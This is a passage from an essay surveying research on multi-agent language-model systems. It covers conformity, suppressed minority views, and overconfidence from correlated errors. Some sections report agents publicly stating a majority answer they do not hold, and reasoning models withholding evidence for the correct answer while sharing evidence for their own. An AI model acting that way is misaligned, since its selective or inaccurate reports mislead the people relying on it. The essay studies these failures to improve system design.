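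Ni and Zou decoded the agent's hidden states as it began its second answer. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's internal numbers into words the model is likely to use. They counted a hit if "Spain" ranked among the top 100 tokens in a vocabulary of at least 128,000. The scores below are the hit rate for the agent's original premise minus the hit rate for an unrelated one, among agents that gave in. They also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it.

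| Model | Gave in | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that stated the majority's answer still clearly represented the premise of their own answer. This was true of all four models when the first answer was hidden, so the models weren't just reading the premise back from the transcript.

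A model may work out "Spain" from the question and still produce "Rome" without having anything we would call a belief, so we can't conclude that these agents secretly disagreed. Ni and Zou also pushed the hidden states towards the original premise to see if the original answer came back. At the best setting, the answer returned in 41% of cases with the smaller Qwen model and 19% with the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated premise. The push had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

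Reading hidden states does not give a better vote either. When copies of each model debated freely, the answers Ni and Zou decoded from the hidden states were no more accurate in the first round than the stated answers (71% against 76% for Qwen3.5-4B). The experiment supports the claim that agreement can be shallower than it looks more strongly than the claim that the silent dissenters are right.

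Hiding the first answer may matter more to developers. Qwen3.5-4B gave in eleven times as often when it couldn't see its first answer. A system that asks a subagent to reconsider its report should probably include that report in the request, though Llama gave in less often when it couldn't see its first answer.

### When withheld dissent makes discussion fail

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, ask how much withholding a team can tolerate. In their mathematical model, agents choose between a right and a wrong answer over several rounds. Each has a private answer and a public one, and sees only the public answers of others. Four things can happen:

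- An agent that privately disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway, with probability c.
- An agent that has done this adopts the majority's answer privately too, with probability a.
- An agent that states its own view may reconsider it, and is more likely to do so the more dissent it sees. If everyone else disagrees, the probability is ρ.
- An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r.

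Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. Each right agent that speaks up converts ρr wrong agents on average, but has a chance of ρ(1 − r) of being talked out of its own answer. The net gain is γ = ρ(2r − 1). In each round, the number of agents that are privately right is therefore multiplied by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority grows if this is above 1, which happens when c is below the critical rate

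c* = γ / (γ + a).

With a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, γ is 0.6 and the critical withholding rate is about 55%. If agents withhold 30% of the time, the minority grows by 27% per round. If they withhold 80% of the time, it shrinks by 28% per round and the team settles on the wrong answer.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models on hidden-profile tasks. They defined an agent's private answer as the one it gave when told that nobody would see it. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. The further a team's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less the team gained from discussion compared with a simple vote. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a set of medical cases, but not clearly on a set of multi-step factual questions.

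Encouraging agents to speak up may not be enough. When the experimenters forced agents to withhold dissent every time, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When they forced agents never to withhold it, only one of four models gained more than before. Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less than others, but they also privately adopted the majority's answer more often, which lowers the critical rate. Switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful.

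The model underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority. It tracks only verdicts, but those recoveries happened when a hidden clue was revealed. This fits the evidence on minority findings, where sharing the facts themselves helped most.

Reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence for the correct one. Mansuri and colleagues observed this in discussions, but a subagent working alone could do the same. If A had seen the water tests and still blamed the leak, it might report only the press release.

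### Why isolation protects dissent

Isolated subagents face a majority only if the system shows them the other agents' answers or the integrator's draft, though even a little exposure is enough. In *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026), four agents judged 480 cases in areas such as financial compliance and content moderation. Each decided alone whether to proceed, block or ask for a review, then read scripted comments that hinted at the group's view without stating any vote.

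Accuracy fell in all nine models, from 77.6% to 61.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 77.0% to 29.2% with the small Qwen-2.5-7B. Neutral comments lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy only to 75.2%, so the hints caused most of its drop. An integrator that tells D "the other reports seem to be pointing towards the leak" gives D a hint of this kind.

The experimenters then showed the agents what the others had decided in private. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, 95% of the agents that had abandoned a correct answer returned to it, and the figure for the other models ranged from 62% to 100%. This is a good reason to store every subagent's first answer before it reads anything from the others. But most of the private decisions were correct, so some agents may have recovered by following a correct majority, which would not help a dissenter who was the only one right from the start.

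In *ArcticSwarm*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested isolation in a web research system with an integrator and up to 16 subagents. The subagents post findings to a shared board, and the integrator can stop a subagent from reading the board while it searches. Teams stuck with a wrong first candidate in 22.3% of runs with this restriction, and in 32.2% when every subagent could read the board. Without the restriction, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.8%.

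In 14.8% of the isolated search tasks, the integrator's instruction named a candidate that was already on the board, so the isolation wasn't complete. Developers who want independent judgments therefore have to check what the integrator writes as well as what the subagents can read. They also still need a later review, because accuracy fell by 5.9 points when Yoon and colleagues removed the checks that candidates had to pass before the system accepted them.

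### The audit of medical systems

Even if D reports its dissent, the integrator can drop it or outvote it. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on this. It examined six systems in which agents play medical specialists, give opinions and work towards a joint answer. Each system ran on 100 questions for each of 24 combinations of a question set and a model, making 14,400 cases in all. Half the question sets were text only and half included medical images.

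The list of failures came from a separate collection of 3,600 logs. A language model coded 720 of them, and two clinical experts turned the results into ten types of failure. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked the 14,400 cases for these failures without interfering in them.

| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Stating facts that the case or image doesn't support | 16.6% |
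| | Ignoring the image or text that the question is about | 4.6% |
| Discussion | Repeating initial views | 98.4% |
| | Giving generic answers in a specialist role | 42.7% |
| | Assigning specialists who don't fit the case | 22.7% |
| | Leaving conflicts unresolved | 9.3% |
| Combining the views | Trusting an agent's role instead of checking the evidence | 28.8% |
| | Contradicting an earlier round | 18.5% |
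| | Overlooking contradictions between agents' reasons | 5.5% |
| | Suppressing a correct minority view | 5.1% |

(The shares for unsuitable specialists and for contradicting an earlier round cover only the cases where those failures were possible.)

The figure for suppressed minorities looks low partly because it includes the many cases in which nobody disagreed. Systems suppressed a correct minority in 3.8% of cases when they first combined the views, and in 17% to 19% of cases in the second and third rounds. They combined views about 4,800 times in a first round but only 310 times in a second, and the cases that went on were mostly those where agents still disagreed. The later figures are therefore closer to the risk that a correct dissenter faces, but they don't show that more rounds make an integrator worse.

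In one of these cases, the agents were asked whether a brain scan showed enlargement of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. The radiology agent correctly answered yes, but the cardiology and internal medicine agents both described the ventricles as normal. The integrating agent noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but chose "normal" because two of the three agents supported it. It had received the radiology agent's dissent intact and could have looked at the scan again.

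Giving the radiologist more weight would have produced the right answer here, but it isn't a safe rule. Trusting an agent because of its role was a much more common failure than suppressing a correct minority. In a pelvic scan case, two specialists agreed and the integrating agent followed the one labelled "Radiology", again without checking the image. All the specialists in a system ran on the same model, so the label is weak evidence of expertise.

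Disagreement about reasons can disappear even when specialists reach the same verdict. In another case, three specialists chose the same option but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The integrating agent described the differences as a matter of terminology, so a reader would not have known that the specialists' reasons could not all be right.

These rates are approximate. Medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's judgments. They rejected 48 of the 200 in which it had found a failure, and found that it had missed a failure in 6 of the other 200. The category of suppressed minorities includes both dropped and outvoted dissent, so the audit can't show which is more common.

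Summaries in general are known to drop dissenting views. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes how language models weaken minority views and present a false consensus when they summarise conflicting reviews. Across different models, the summaries reflected disagreement more reliably when a separate procedure first merged the opinions and the language model only wrote up the result. An integrator could do something similar by listing each subagent's verdict before it starts the answer.

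### The case for following the majority

The scan shows that a majority can be wrong, but an integrator that sides with majorities may still be following the best policy available. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If they split two to one, the probability that the lone dissenter is right is

p(1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p)] = 1 − p.

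If the agents are right 70% of the time, the dissenter is right 30% of the time. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for siding with the majority. But if a correct change helps as much as a mistaken one hurts, overturning a majority is worthwhile only when the dissenter is right more than half the time.

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, measured how often a lone dissenting agent is right. Three agents running on models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) debated 1,754 questions from six test sets. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5%). Always siding with the minority would have corrected 175 answers and spoiled 511, lowering accuracy by 19.16 percentage points.

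The share of split votes in which the minority was right ranged from 14% on a test of pronoun resolution to 47% on a test of common-sense questions. A two-to-one majority on the common-sense test was barely more reliable than a coin toss.

Asking a stronger model to decide did not help either. GPT-4o read the debates and overturned 164 majorities, of which 70 had been wrong and 94 right, so accuracy fell by 1.37 points. It had some ability to recognise correct minorities, since 43% of those it sided with were right, compared with 25.5% overall, but more than half had to be right for accuracy to improve. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do better.

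The method that He and colleagues proposed overturned far fewer majorities, 48 in all, and was right to do so in 39 cases. It uses a model built from decision trees to estimate whether the minority is right, based on 22 features of the debate. These include how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the minority kept its position, and whether it brought new arguments. The method raised accuracy by 1.71 points, while perfect choices would have raised it by 10.

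The gain may be somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues chose the cut-off for each test set using the same results they used to measure the gain. With a single cut-off for all the sets, also chosen afterwards, the gain was 1.08 points. It was also uneven, at 8 points on school mathematics and 0.3 on pronouns. The three most important features count endorsements during a debate, and subagents that never talk to each other don't produce any.

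### Comparing reasoning where agents diverge

An integrator with isolated subagents can still compare their reasons. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, present a method called AgentAuditor that does this in four steps:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree. Shared reasoning forms the trunk, and each disagreement starts a new branch.
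3. At each fork, a language model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with the better support.
4. It follows that branch to the next fork, and so on to an answer. It can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example, agents had to work out how much pizza a group needed. One branch mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes, and another counted a person named Kate, who wasn't in the group. Both errors are easy to miss in a full solution but fairly obvious when it is compared with a branch without them.

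Over four multi-agent systems and four test sets, AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote, while a judge that read the full solutions was about half a point less accurate than the vote. The difference between the two was largest on school mathematics. When only a minority was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer 65% of the time and the judge 7%. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the majority's answer 97% of the time and the judge 90%. At these rates, AgentAuditor improves on voting if the minority is right in more than about 4% of such cases, and the judge does so only if the minority is right in more than about 61%.

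Part of the improvement may come from training, because Yang and colleagues trained the auditing model on examples in which the number of supporters did not indicate the right branch. The agents ran on small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the strongest of these, which already got over 90% of the school mathematics right, the gain shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. If every agent makes the same mistake, the auditing model has no fork to examine.

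The method suits mathematics because a solution naturally breaks into steps that a reader can check. A research report often doesn't, and the model examining the point where two reports diverge may need to see the sources. In the factory leak example, A and D diverge over whether the chemical reached the residents. Comparing their reasoning would direct the integrator to the press release and the water tests, but the integrator would still have to open both and find out where the samples came from.

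Looking for evidence can also help when no agent dissents. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), medical agents that had all given the same answer received evidence from a search for reasons to doubt it. They abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of their right ones. Telling them to reconsider without giving them the evidence changed nothing. Most wrong answers survived, so the check is more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for confirming correct ones.

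### Keeping dissent on record

A dissent can be worth reporting even when it shouldn't change the answer. Suppose three subagents conclude that a town's water is safe, one concludes that it isn't, and the integrator correctly gives the dissenter a 25% chance of being right. "The water is probably safe" is then the best short answer. But if drinking contaminated water would be ten times as bad as the cost and trouble of buying bottled water, a resident should buy bottled water whenever the risk is above 10%. An answer that leaves out the dissent hides a risk that should change what the resident does.

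Blending conflicting views into a compromise loses the dissent. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), answers that merged all the agents' proposals lost to a single model's answer 82% of the time. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), which compares historical accounts, gives the example of two sources that report 15,000 and 1,500 casualties. The average is 8,250, which neither source supports, so a summary should report the discrepancy.

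A record of the votes can also show how much a result depends on the choice of judges. *Privacy Washing* (2026) used three language models as judges to find contradictions in privacy policies. On one set of policies, the panel initially confirmed 33 contradictions, 16 of them by two-to-one votes with the same judge dissenting. That judge, a Google model, found contradictions about half as often as the others. A reader who sees only the total would not know that almost half of it depends on which models were on the panel. The pattern also suggests that this judge applied a stricter standard throughout, so its dissent in any one case is weaker evidence about that case.

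The main objection to recording dissent is that it creates false balance. A reader who learns that "subagents disagreed" may treat the question as evenly split when one side has almost no support. Dissents would also be very common. If five subagents each reach the right conclusion 80% of the time, independently of one another, at least one of them is wrong in 67% of cases. With a hundred subagents, nearly every answer would come with a mistaken dissent, and readers would soon skip them.

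This is a good objection to presenting all views as equals, and *The Rashomon Wikipedia* itself warns against false balance where one account is demonstrably wrong. The objection is weaker against saying what each side relies on. In the factory leak, the integrator could write: "Three subagents blamed the leak, all relying on one press release. A fourth found no contamination in tests of the local water, but nobody has confirmed where the samples came from." If D had instead relied on an anonymous forum post, saying so would show how weak its dissent was.

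Zhu and colleagues recommend that medical systems show clinicians the votes, the dissenters' reasons and any remaining contradictions, though they did not test whether this improves clinicians' decisions. US intelligence estimates have long included notes in which an agency explains why it disagrees. A system with a hundred subagents would have to be more selective. For instance, it could report a dissent only if the dissent relies on evidence the majority didn't have or would change what the user should do.

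## Overconfidence from combining reports that share errors

An integrator that records D's dissent must still estimate how likely it is that the leak caused the illness. Three subagents say it did, and agreement normally makes a conclusion more probable, but how much more depends on whether the same error could have affected all three.

### Averaging and multiplying

The integrator can combine the subagents' probabilities by averaging them:

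p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

It can also start from the odds before any report came in, the prior odds, and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each report. The likelihood ratio L is how many times more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

final odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

Averaging the subagents' probabilities and multiplying their odds can give very different answers. Suppose the prior odds are even and five subagents each put the probability at 70%. The average is 70%. But a probability of 70% means odds of 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33, and multiplying the five odds gives 2.33⁵ ≈ 69, which is a probability of 98.6%.

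Multiplying is right if each subagent has separate evidence and their errors are independent, while averaging is right if all five have judged the same evidence and their answers differ only through random errors of judgement. Five readings of one document contain no more evidence than one reading, so combining them should smooth out the differences without increasing confidence. Most sets of reports in a research system fall between these two cases.

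### The factory leak with a prior of 0.2

Suppose the probability that the leak caused the illness was 0.2 before any reports came in, so the prior odds are 0.25. Suppose also that each "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 3 and D's "no" has a ratio of 1/4. This example omits E's weak hint.

- If the integrator counts A, B and C separately, the odds are 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 1/4 ≈ 1.69, a probability of 0.63.
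- If it counts their shared press release once, the odds are 0.25 × 3 × 1/4 ≈ 0.19, a probability of 0.16.

Given the same reports, the integrator would tell the user that the leak is probably to blame in one case and probably not in the other.

Averaging the probabilities reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it. The copies no longer multiply the odds, but together they still get three times D's weight. The evidence from A, B or C alone gives a probability of 43%, and the evidence from D alone gives 6%. The average of all four is 34%, compared with 24% if A, B and C count as one.

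A subagent's stated probability normally includes the prior already. If the integrator multiplied A's odds (0.75) by D's (0.0625), it would count the low prior twice and get a probability of 4%. It first has to divide each subagent's odds by the prior odds, which recovers the ratios of 3 and 1/4.

### Shared sources and shared models

Treating A, B and C as separate evidence is double counting, since all three rest on one source. Intelligence analysts call a form of this circular reporting, with well-known cases before the Iraq war. Errors can also be correlated when the sources are separate. Suppose three subagents read results from three laboratories, all of which mark the chemical "ND" for "not detected". If the subagents run on the same model and it misreads ND as "no data", all three will report that the tests were inconclusive.

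A record of provenance would not reveal this error, because the three reports have three different sources. Running the subagents on different models might prevent it, but would not help with A, B and C, which would still be repeating one press release. *Grading the Narrators* (2026), which adapts the study of chains of transmission in Islamic scholarship to AI systems, therefore counts one report as corroborating another only if they differ in both model family and original source.

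An integrator cannot identify shared sources from outlet names alone. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading prompt that groups sources by "evidence root", meaning where each source's support for a claim ultimately comes from. Two reporters who gather facts separately at the same event count as independent, while an article that paraphrases another does not.

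Correlated errors reduce the value of agreement gradually. In a model used by *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), agents are right or wrong together with probability r, and otherwise err independently. Suppose a subagent says yes 60% of the time if the leak is to blame and 20% of the time if it isn't, for a likelihood ratio of 3. Once one subagent has said yes, a second yes has a ratio of only

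(r + 0.6(1 − r)) / (r + 0.2(1 − r)).

The ratio is 3 if r is 0, about 1.9 if r is 0.2, about 1.1 if r is 0.77, and 1 if r is 1. When r is 1, the second report adds nothing, just as a copy of the first would add nothing.

### Whether models discount copies

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether language models treat copies of a report as further confirmation. They made up false claims about invented people and showed each model either one news report of a claim or three identical reports from different outlets. In another condition, they added a note that the three reports were reprints of one wire story. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

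| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The increase from one report to three copies was statistically significant only for the two small models. Correct reasoning would give the same figure in the first and last columns. The note had almost no effect on the small models and too much on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected claims it would often have accepted from a single report. Gemini was much more consistent when it could also answer "unsure", giving that answer for 89% of claims with one report and for every claim with the note. An integrator should probably have that option too.

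In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. Their text-comparison program recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that a language model had reworded. Comparing the wording of B's and C's articles might therefore not reveal the press release behind them.

Newer models can weight reports very well when they know how strongly the reports' errors are correlated. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report alone was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated the correlation between errors from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as 3 independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3,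 1.27 if it is 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies. At correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted them almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, and counted three copies as 2.9 reports.

Shao and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, instructing models to count each source only once. This made Haiku's answers more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when their errors were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, which raised their typical error on independent reports from almost zero to about 21 percentage points.

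The same could happen in the factory leak. If the newspaper behind B had also phoned the hospital, its article would add information beyond the press release, and an integrator that counted the two as one source would lose that information. But an integrator rarely has figures like those in the prompt. It first has to discover that the reports are related, which Shao and colleagues had already done for the models.

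### The effective number of independent reports

A standard formula converts n correlated estimates into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose every estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of the average error is then

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

For independent estimates it would be σ²/n. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies this to agents' votes and solves for the number of independent votes that would have the same variance:

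n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten estimates are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones when the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.2, and to about 1.3 when r is 0.77. However many subagents a developer adds, the effective number of independent estimates stays below 1/r, which is 5 at r = 0.2 and 1.3 at r = 0.77. At r = 0.77, adding one subagent to the first reduces the variance of the average error about half as much as adding 99 would.

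The formula assumes that all pairs of reports are equally correlated, but reports from research systems often aren't. Suppose three of six reports are copies of one another and the other three are independent. Three of the 15 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.2. The formula then gives 6/(1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3, although there are four separate pieces of evidence, because it describes a plain average, in which the copied report gets three times its proper weight. An integrator that merges the copies first can use all four pieces in full.

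Measuring r also requires knowing the correct answers. Two accurate agents will agree on most items because both are right, even if their errors are independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore computes the correlation separately for correct and incorrect items. The estimate of 0.52 for five models in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) is probably too high because it is based on the spread of votes over all the packages together. This method would count five perfect models as one, since they would always agree.

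### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

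These rates aren't correlations, so they can't go into the formula for the effective number. They may also reflect how tempting some wrong options are more than any similarity between the models. If two models independently chose among three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they would agree 54% of the time. But agreement on a tempting wrong option misleads an integrator that counts votes just as much as agreement caused by similarity.

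Spiro reports in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

I would be wrong to take this as proof that the models reason alike, because Spiro's measure counts bad luck as error.

Error here means the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if 50% is the best possible forecast each time. The 0.77 correlation therefore indicates how little these models gain from averaging, but it is a poor measure of how much of their reasoning they share. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared flaw. Averaging their forecasts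 would leave a bias of about 11 points.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show that shared errors can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. They put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

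The vote was still better than the average model, which scored about 0.75, and a developer may not know beforehand which model is best. But a majority vote of 15 independent models with that average accuracy would have scored about 0.98. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

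Even unanimous agreement can be misleading when judges share errors. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

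Stronger models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models picked the better of two responses. Ten judges made from five small models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

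Shared errors also made uncertain results look firm. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether the ten small judges significantly preferred one side. In up to 28% of these samples, the preference was significant when the judges' 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but not when each pair counted as one observation.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation between strong models. Suppose three judges err independently on 5% of pairs, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. All three will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, so their errors will appear correlated at about 0.33. Kohli's figures have a related weakness, because the reference was the majority opinion of 100 people on sentences that people often disagree about.

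Knowing in advance which models fail together would help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict this from how well two models' responses compress when joined, since responses with similar patterns compress well together. They removed the part of this measure that depends only on which characters the responses contain, then compared 38 models on 100 open-ended prompts.

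Pairs whose responses were less alike in this sense shared fewer wrong answers on all ten unrelated tests, after adjustment for ability and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.22, too weak to predict much about a particular pair. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models produces a better team.

### When agreement deserves more confidence

In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built agents from four open models and five prompting styles, and measured the team's confidence as the share of agents that gave the winning answer. On a test of common misconceptions, agents answered in a chain, each reading the answers before its own. The team was overconfident after this communication, with a winning share higher than its accuracy. Reading other answers turned 32% of the right answers wrong and corrected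 only 9% of the wrong ones. However, an integrator that always discounts agreement can become underconfident.

On school mathematics, where the agents answered alone, the share of agents giving the most common answer understated the chance that it was right. This happens because independent mistakes rarely lead to the same number. If three of six agents calculate 42 and the others get 17, 58 and 90, only half the agents support 42, but it is very probably right. A yes-or-no question, such as the one about the factory leak, has only one possible wrong answer, so this reason for extra confidence doesn't apply.

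Vote shares were less reliable when agents communicated in chains but more reliable after they debated. The average gap between vote share and accuracy was 18.0 percentage points when agents worked alone, 19.5 in chains and 14.6 after debate. Correcting the shares against a record of past results reduced the overall average gap from 18.0 to 7.0 points. Huang and colleagues' method, which also uses data on which agents tend to fail together, reduced it to 5.6.

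Errors were more independent when agents worked alone. The correlation between two agents' errors was about 18 points higher in chains than among agents working alone, and 12 points higher after debate. It was only 1 point higher when a single agent read the answers of others that had worked separately, the layout most like a research system. But most agents in that layout never saw another's answer, so the result is weak evidence about the one agent that read them all.

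When sources are independent, an average is too cautious, and the integrator can correct it by extremizing, which means pushing the average away from 0.5. A common way is to raise the odds to a power a greater than 1:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (p / (1 − p))ᵃ.

For the five subagents that each said 70%, a = 5 gives 98.6%, the same as multiplying, and a = 1 gives 70%. Setting a to the effective number of reports is a reasonable choice in between. Five reports count as 2.8 at a correlation of 0.2, which gives 91%, and as 1.2 at a correlation of 0.77, which gives 74%. This choice is exact when the errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, and approximate otherwise. For three agreeing reports at a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 1.88, whereas Shao and colleagues' exact value for yes-or-no reports is 1.70.

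Pushing the combined estimate away from 0.5 gives poor results when the prior is far from 0.5. Suppose three subagents with separate evidence each put the probability of the leak at 43%, up from a prior of 20%. Extremizing with a = 3 lowers this to 30%, but multiplying the likelihood ratios gives 87%. All three found evidence for the leak, so the combined estimate should move further from the prior. Extremizing can also make the estimate worse if the subagents are already overconfident, as the agents that judged programming solutions were.

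### Combining estimates when the correlation is unknown

Engineers who combine sensor readings often don't know how correlated the errors are. Suppose three robots share estimates of a position. The first sends its estimate to the second, which combines it with its own and sends the result to the third. The third does the same and sends the result back to the first. This result includes the first robot's original information mixed with other measurements, and the robot has no way to determine how much of it is new.

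Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a solution in 1997 called covariance intersection, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) describes as the most popular method for this problem. Each estimate x comes with a covariance matrix P, which records how uncertain its components are and how their errors are related. The inverse, P⁻¹, measures precision. For two independent estimates, the precisions simply add up:

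P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹.

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead, with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P[ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂].

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the user can choose the weight ω to minimise the total variance of the result. Combining an estimate with an exact copy of itself this way leaves its precision unchanged for any ω.

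Covariance intersection never overstates the precision of the combined estimate, whatever the true correlation between the two original estimates, as long as neither of them overstates its own precision. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains this geometrically. If each estimate's uncertainty is drawn as an ellipse, the ellipse of the best possible combination lies inside the overlap of the two. Covariance intersection produces an ellipse that encloses the whole overlap, so it is large enough for every possible correlation.

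Covariance intersection can lose precision. Suppose one robot's estimate has a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another's has the reverse. With ω = 1/2, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions. If the errors are independent, adding the precisions would give a variance of 0.8, so covariance intersection yields only half the available precision. *State Estimation* (2026) attributes this pessimism to the method's treatment of all the data as completely correlated.

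For a single number, covariance intersection is no better than using the more precise estimate alone, because giving that estimate all the weight produces the smallest variance. The method is useful mainly when each estimate is more precise about a different quantity, as with the two robots.

An integrator that reads prose has no covariance matrices, but it can borrow the rule that the weights add up to 1. For likelihood ratios, this means

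L = L₁^ω₁ × L₂^ω₂ × … × Lₙ^ωₙ, with ω₁ + ω₂ + … + ωₙ = 1.

A, B and C each have a ratio of 3, so combining them with any weights also gives a ratio of 3. The integrator would reach the right result without finding the press release.

But the integrator shouldn't put D in the same group. Weighting all four reports equally would give a probability of 29%, because D's measurements would get only a quarter of their proper weight. The water tests don't depend on the press release, so the integrator can multiply D's ratio by the group's to get 0.16. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) examines a similar engineering method, which treats the part of an error known to be independent separately from the part with unknown correlation.

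The integrator can also combine reports with different strengths in prose. It can take the date of the leak from a newspaper and the concentration of the chemical from a laboratory, without treating the fact that both reports give the leak as the cause as a reason to be more confident in either detail.

The engineers' guarantee doesn't hold for subagents' reports. Being cautious about a measurement widens its margin of error, but discounting evidence on a yes-or-no question moves the answer towards the prior, so if the prior is wrong, the cautious answer is wrong too. The guarantee also requires inputs that don't overstate their precision, and subagents often overstate theirs.

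The integrator can calculate the answer twice, once treating agreeing reports as independent and once treating them as copies. If both results support the same conclusion, it can give the range without tracing every source. In the factory leak example, the results are 0.63 and 0.16, so it should find out where A, B and C got their information before it answers.

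## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate as a human example

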